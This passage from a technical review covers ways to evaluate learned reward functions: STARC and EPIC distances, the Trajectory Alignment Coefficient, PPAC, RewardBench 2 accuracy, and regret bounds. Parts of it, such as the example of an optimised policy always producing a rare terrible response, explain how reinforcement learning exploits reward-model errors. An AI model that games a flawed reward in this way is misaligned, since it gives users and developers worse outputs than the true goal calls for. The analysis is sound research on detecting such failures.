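A demonstrator whose true reward is P behaves exactly like one whose true reward is −P, because shaping doesn't affect its behaviour. But if the distance uses a different discount factor γ₃, we can write

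P = [γ₃Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ₂ − γ₃)Φ(s').

STARC removes the bracket because it is shaping for γ₃. The rest is small if γ₂ and γ₃ are close, but this makes no difference because STARC divides each canonical reward by its size. With a suitable Φ, P and −P rank policies in opposite orders and are at a distance of 1. The algorithm receives the same behaviour in both cases, so the reward it learns must be at least 0.5 from one of them. If γ₃ equals γ₂, then γ₃ must differ from γ₁. The same argument then applies to the learned reward, with two opposite rewards that fit the same behaviour equally well.

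This is a serious problem for inferring what people value from what they do. Estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary considerably, and Skalse and Abate cite a large body of behavioural research suggesting that people don't discount at a constant rate. A wrong β in the Boltzmann model is harmless, though, because it only rescales the learned reward, and rescaling doesn't change STARC distances.

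### How much to read into the worst case

The three-state example relies on rewards of about 200 that almost cancel, even though the two routes differ in value by only 1. If the two discount factors differed by 0.001 instead of 0.01, the rewards would have to be about 2,000. An evaluator who knew that no reward in this environment was larger than 10 could rule out such cases. Changing γ by 0.01 would then change the value of the detour by at most 0.1, so a direct route that was better by 1 would still be better.

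Limiting the size of rewards doesn't always help. The same paper proves that a slightly wrong transition rule also rules out any guarantee below 0.5, and illustrates this with a slippery grid. In a version of its example, an agent that tries to go right is equally likely to move right, up-right or down-right. One reward gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If both rewards give each leftward move the negative of the matching rightward move's value, a demonstrator on the slippery grid behaves the same way under either. But on a grid where every move goes where the agent intends, the agent should go right under the first reward and left under the second.

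The paper also shows that if behaviour varies continuously with the reward, as it does for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, then knowing the policy only approximately can't guarantee any distance below 1 between the learned reward and the true one. For example, two demonstrators with very weak and opposite preferences both act almost at random, so a finite sample may not tell them apart, even though their rewards are at the maximum distance. This matters less when preferences are strong, but the theorem doesn't treat that case separately.

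All these results concern the worst case, in which a single bad pair of rewards can rule out a guarantee. An algorithm could still learn a good reward nearly every time. The paper therefore suggests restricting the analysis to a set of plausible rewards, such as simple ones. The learned reward is then within ε of the true reward with probability at least 1 − δ if the true reward is in the set with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm always picks a reward from the set when one fits, and the guarantee holds within the set. The evaluator doesn't have to know the true reward, but does have to justify the claim that it is probably in the set, which the demonstrations alone can't establish.

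## How can a learned reward be checked when the true reward is unknown?

People who can't write down a reward function can often still tell good behaviour from bad, so several checks use judgements of behaviour in place of the true reward. These checks only need someone to compare a limited set of trajectories or answers, whereas EPIC, DARD and STARC need a reference reward value for every transition they sample.

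### Comparing two rankings of trajectories

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC). A person ranks some trajectories from best to worst, and the evaluator ranks the same trajectories by their return under the reward function. TAC is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings:

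TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. If the person compares only some of the pairs, the formula uses only those.

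The person can also rank probability distributions over trajectories. In a driving example, a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and a crash has −50. The person ranks these three outcomes along with a gamble that has a 90 per cent chance of a safe trip and a 10 per cent chance of a crash.

| Item | Expected return | Rank under the reward | Person's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
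| Gamble | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

The rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on whether the gamble is better than staying parked, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

Without the gamble, TAC would be 1, and the evaluator would not notice that the crash penalty is too small. A penalty above 90 would put the gamble below staying parked and raise TAC to 1. But if the person would rather stay parked than accept even a 1 per cent chance of a crash, the penalty needs to be above 990. With these four items, TAC would be 1 for a penalty of either 100 or 1,000, because it measures only how well the reward agrees with the person on the items they compared.

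Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change TAC, and neither does adding a constant if trajectories never end. In tasks that end, a constant adds more to the return of longer trajectories, which can change how trajectories are ranked. Potential shaping doesn't change TAC if both items in every compared pair have the same distribution of starting states. Muslimani and colleagues prove that this condition is also necessary, because otherwise some potential would reverse the order of a pair. S'-redistribution can change TAC when the items are single trajectories, because it moves reward between different outcomes of the same action.

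People can rank only a limited number of trajectories, so Muslimani and colleagues tested how many are enough. They scored 54 reward functions in Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid world where the agent has to find food and water and can't eat while thirsty. They then compared the scores from small samples with the scores from 1,200 trajectories. The average rank correlation was 0.83 with 12 trajectories, 0.93 with 25 and 0.98 with 100. With 12, the correlation varied considerably between samples (standard deviation about 0.1). The researchers recommend choosing trajectories that show clearly different behaviour, such as those from agents at different stages of training.

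A user study also tested whether TAC helps people choose rewards. Eleven people with reinforcement learning experience repeatedly chose between two reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty, after seeing a ranking of 12 trajectories with videos. Each participant made choices under three conditions. A choice counted as successful if agents trained on the chosen reward spent more steps without hunger, which is the task's own measure of performance.

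| What participants saw | Successful choices | Workload (scale of 1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Reward functions and TAC | 93% | 1.96 |
| Reward functions, TAC and a plot of both rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Participants were also faster with TAC, but the difference was not statistically significant and didn't include the time needed to produce the ranking.

The study shows that practitioners can use the score, but it is weaker evidence that TAC works without a true reward. The researchers told participants that the ranking came from a domain expert, but they had computed it from the task's own measure, which they also used to judge the participants' choices. Most of the choices were between very unequal rewards. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on one reward ended with an average of about 30 to 52 steps without hunger, and agents trained on the other ended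 with fewer than 2.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues preferred TAC to the performance of trained policies for comparing learned rewards with known true ones, partly because TAC tests how a reward ranks all the sampled trajectories, not only the best. This is an advantage over watching a single policy, but the result still depends on which trajectories the evaluator samples.

### Generating policies in order of quality

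*Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) argues that pairwise comparisons are too coarse to separate good rewards from moderately good ones. Its Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) uses comparisons to generate a sequence of policies, from bad to good, and checks whether the learned reward ranks them in that order.

The data are pairs of trajectories that start in the same state, one preferred and one rejected. The method assumes that all the preferred trajectories come from one expert policy, which is optimal for the true reward, and that the rejected ones all come from a worse policy. It then works as follows:

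1. Train a policy to imitate the rejected trajectories.
2. From the preferred trajectories, estimate Q(s, a), the true return from taking action a in state s and then acting as the expert would.
3. Improve the policy repeatedly. Each update multiplies the probability of every action by exp(Q(s, a)/α), where α controls the size of the step, and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1.
4. Keep K policies from this sequence, spaced roughly evenly by estimated value.
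5. Run these policies from each starting state in the data and rank them by their average return under the learned reward.
6. Compute the Spearman correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between ranks, between this ranking and the order in which the method generated the policies. PPAC is the average over starting states.

The evaluator generates the policies once and can use them to score any number of rewards, without training a policy on each reward. The policies still have to run in the environment.

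Wang and colleagues tested PPAC on HalfCheetah and on DoorKey, a grid world where the agent has to pick up a key and open a door to reach the goal. They built five rewards intended to range from perfect to useless. In the table, a lower STARC distance is better, while higher TAC and PPAC are better.

| Reward | DoorKey: STARC | DoorKey: TAC | DoorKey: PPAC | HalfCheetah: STARC | HalfCheetah: TAC | HalfCheetah: PPAC |
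|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 0.98 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Shaped | 1.32 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for a second goal | 1.66 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 1.73 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random | 1.60 | −1 | −0.94 | 1.89 | −1 | −0.93 |

PPAC is the only measure in the table that puts all five rewards in the intended order on both tasks. Two simpler ways of generating the policies did worse. When the researchers added increasing noise to a policy that imitated the expert, the true reward scored 0.83 in DoorKey, lower than the reward with a small bonus, which scored 0.91. When they used checkpoints from adversarial imitation learning, the first four rewards in HalfCheetah all scored between 0.95 and 0.98.

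The comparison with the distance metrics is less informative. Wang and colleagues ran a version of STARC to represent all three metrics, and did not run EPIC or DARD. The true STARC distance of a shaped reward is 0, so the distances of 1.32 and 0.67 must be estimation errors, like the 0.90 that Skalse and colleagues found in Reacher. EPIC's estimator removes shaping much more reliably and might have done better.

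The choice of trajectories also put TAC at a disadvantage. Every pair contained one trajectory from a fully trained policy and one from a half-trained policy, so any reward that favoured the better policy scored 1. Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking a wider range of behaviour, which would have made the test harder. The experiment also relied on the intended order of the five rewards being correct, and didn't compare the scores with the regret of policies trained on each reward.

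PPAC has a more basic problem, which is that demonstrations don't determine Q. If Q were known, anyone who also knew the dynamics could work out the average reward for each action as

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(S')],

where V is the expert's value function, the average of Q over the expert's actions. But many different Q functions, like many different rewards, fit an optimal demonstrator's behaviour equally well. The estimate in step 2 is one of these. In effect, PPAC compares one learned reward with another.

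Even with an exact Q, the assumed order can be wrong because an update can lower the policy's true value. Wang and colleagues state that every update raises it in every state, but there are exceptions. Suppose an agent can go left and receive 5, or go right and then choose between a good action worth 10 and a bad one worth 0. The rejected policy goes left or right with equal probability and picks the good action only 1 per cent of the time. Its value is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 2.55. Q is 5 for going left and 10 for going right, since the expert would then pick the good action. With α = 5, one update raises the chance of going right to 73 per cent, but the chance of picking the good action only to 7 per cent, so the policy's value falls to 1.85. Three more updates raise it to 3.7, 7.9 and 9.6. If PPAC used these five policies, the true reward would score only 0.9, because it correctly ranks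 the second policy below the first.

Many comparisons also don't fit the assumption that preferred trajectories are optimal. When a labeller compares two clips from an agent that has barely started training, the better clip can still be bad. PPAC is more suitable when the preferred trajectories come from a skilled person. Even then, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a high score is evidence only about the behaviour the trajectories cover.

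### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

A reward model for a language model gives a number to each response to a prompt. Developers usually test its accuracy on comparisons kept out of its training data. Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the model gives the preferred response the highest number.

*RewardBench 2*, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), is a general benchmark of this kind. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including mathematics, factual accuracy, safety and following precise instructions. In most areas, the reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing scores 25 per cent. The Ties area instead uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It tests whether every correct answer scores above every wrong one, and whether that gap is larger than the differences among the correct answers. The best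 model at publication scored 84.1 overall but 66.3 on precise instructions.

The labels in RewardBench 2 mostly represent correctness rather than taste. For example, programs check whether a response follows a precise instruction, and two language models must give the same verdict on whether a response is factually accurate. Other benchmarks are narrower, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists some for long documents, images and the preferences of individual users.

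Accuracy on comparisons has a blind spot similar to TAC's. *Poolwise* (2026) notes that adding any function c(x) of the prompt to a reward changes both responses' scores equally, so it can't change the accuracy. If a reward model adds 100 to the score of every response to a cooking prompt, comparing responses to the same prompt won't reveal it. The shift doesn't affect which response scores highest for a given prompt, but it matters when a developer uses the scores to choose among responses to different prompts. Ratings can reveal the shift because they give each response a number.

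### Does accuracy predict how good the trained model will be?

How to check a learned reward depends on how developers use it. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way with N = 16, on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between the models' scores on the RewardBench 2 benchmark and their average task scores was 0.87.

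Accuracy was a much weaker guide to training results. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a language model with PPO. The lowest-scoring reward models gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 performed about equally well, provided they suited the model being trained. Results dropped sharply when the reward model was built from a different base model than the policy, or had learned from a different mix of prompts. In those cases, some of the benchmark's best reward models barely improved the policy. Picking the top scorer could therefore give worse results than picking a mediocre reward model with the right base.

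Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. They used another reward model as the true reward and as the source of the labels for measuring accuracy. The rank correlation between accuracy and improvement in the true reward stayed below 0.4, and was negative for some models, even though using the same reward model for both purposes should have favoured accuracy.

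They then changed the accuracy measure so that it ignores mistakes unlikely to affect training. Suppose a reward model gives a language model's responses to a prompt an average reward of 2, but gives the preferred response 0.5 and the rejected one 1. This ranking is wrong, but training generally makes responses with below-average rewards less likely, so the rejected response shouldn't become more likely. The new measure therefore doesn't count this as an error. It usually predicted improvement better than plain accuracy did, though its correlations were also below 0.4.

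*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports similarly weak results for reward models that adapt to individual users. The rank correlation between the benchmark's scores and PPO results was 0.37, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two other benchmarks. For best-of-N sampling, it was 0.26, compared with 0.09 for both others. All these coefficients are multiples of 1/35, which suggests the comparison included only six reward models. With so few, even 0.37 could easily be due to chance.

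*R-Align* (2026) reports a more promising result for reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. Accuracy alone was again a poor predictor of training results, but on the HelpSteer3 benchmark, a score that also checks whether the reasons are right had a correlation of 0.947 with those results. A reward model can pick the right response for a bad reason, such as its length, and that reason may lead to wrong verdicts on the responses a policy produces later. However, this method requires a trustworthy judgement of the reasons, and it doesn't work for reward models that output only a number.

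### Labelling goals for EPIC

For some tasks, people can label states to provide a true reward, so EPIC can be used. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies EPIC to rewards from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text description. In the paper's tasks, the true reward is high if the agent has reached a goal state and low otherwise.

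If a reward depends only on the next state, EPIC's canonical form subtracts a constant from it. The EPIC distance is then the Pearson distance between the raw rewards, so nobody has to judge impossible transitions. An evaluator only needs a sample of images, each labeled as showing the goal or not.

Let p be the share of images that show the goal, and let g be the difference between CLIP's average score for goal images and for other images, in standard deviations of all its scores. The correlation is

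ρ = g√(p(1 − p)).

When g is 1 and half the images show the goal, the correlation and the distance are both 0.5. If only 1 per cent show the goal, the correlation is 0.1 and the distance is 0.67. The result depends heavily on the share of goal images in the sample. This approach also works only when a person can recognise success from a single image, so it cannot be used for tasks where it matters how the agent reached the goal.

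### Small errors on the data and large regret afterwards

Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning can give different results with the same reward model because they move different distances from the data. For a single prompt, let D(y) be the probability of response y in the test data, and suppose the learned reward differs from the true one by ε on average over D. If a policy is never more than K times as likely as D to produce any response, the average error on its responses is at most Kε. Choosing the best such policy by the learned reward instead of the true one then loses at most 2Kε in average true reward, by the same argument as in EPIC's regret proof.

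For best-of-N sampling from D, K is at most N, because a response can be picked only if it is among the N samples. With N = 16 and an average error of 0.01, picking responses with the learned reward instead of the true one lowers the average true reward by at most 0.32. Reinforcement learning has no such limit on K unless the developer imposes one. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and one terrible response has a probability of one in a million under D. If its learned reward is 1 and its true reward is −1, this adds only 0.000002 to the average error. But if no other response has as high a learned reward, a fully optimised policy will always produce it, and the regret can be close to 2.

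A small average error ε guarantees low regret if every response is likely enough under the data distribution D. If each response has a probability of at least p, no single error can exceed ε/p, and regret is at most 2ε/p. This bound can be useful in a small environment with a few hundred transitions. A language model has so many possible responses that p is practically zero, which makes the bound too large to be useful.

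Stopping training early can also help. Shang and colleagues prove that if a learned reward is wrong only on responses that the initial policy rarely produces, training on it for a limited time gives nearly the same policy as training on the true reward. The proof covers a simplified model with one prompt and exact gradients, and the required rarity grows exponentially with training time. For example, suppose the reward errors are at most 2, the response features have length at most 1, and the two policies' probabilities for any set of responses must stay within 0.01 of each other. The theorem then requires the initial probability of the affected responses to be below about 1 in 2 million for one unit of training time, and below about 1 in 50 billion for two. It therefore gives no useful guarantee for long training, which can make an initially rare response common.

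Shang and colleagues also show that some errors in a learned reward are helpful. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1 per cent, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20 per cent, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. In their simplest model, training pushes each response up in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average. The push is 0.016 for the best response and 0.28 for the mediocre one, so the policy shifts towards the mediocre response and can stay there for a long time. A learned reward that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 avoids this, although it would score worse on an accuracy test.

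### Whose judgement and which behaviour

The methods differ in whose judgement they rely on and which behaviour they test:

| Method | Whose judgement it relies on | Behaviour it covers | Does it bound regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAC | The person who ranks the trajectories | The ranked trajectories or distributions | No |
| PPAC | The people who chose the preferred trajectories, treated as showing optimal behaviour | Policies between the rejected behaviour and the expert's | No |
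| Held-out accuracy | Labellers, or the programs and language models that check responses | The responses in the test set | No |
| EPIC with goal labels | The people who label the states | The sampled states | Only if the samples cover what the optimal policies do |

A high TAC doesn't by itself bound regret, even if a person ranks every possible trajectory. Suppose an environment has 1,000 possible trajectories, and a learned reward matches the person's ranking except that it puts the worst trajectory first. TAC is then 1 − 4/1,000 = 0.996, yet an agent that optimises the learned reward will choose the worst trajectory. With only 12 trajectories, the same mistake would lower TAC to 0.67, but a sample of 12 from the 1,000 would probably not include the worst one.

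An evaluator can make such a mistake easier to find by training a policy on the learned reward and adding the policy's trajectories to the comparison. If these trajectories have high returns under the learned reward but the person ranks them near the bottom, the reward is wrong where the agent is most likely to exploit it. This check takes the same extra work as the rollout method and can miss the same errors.
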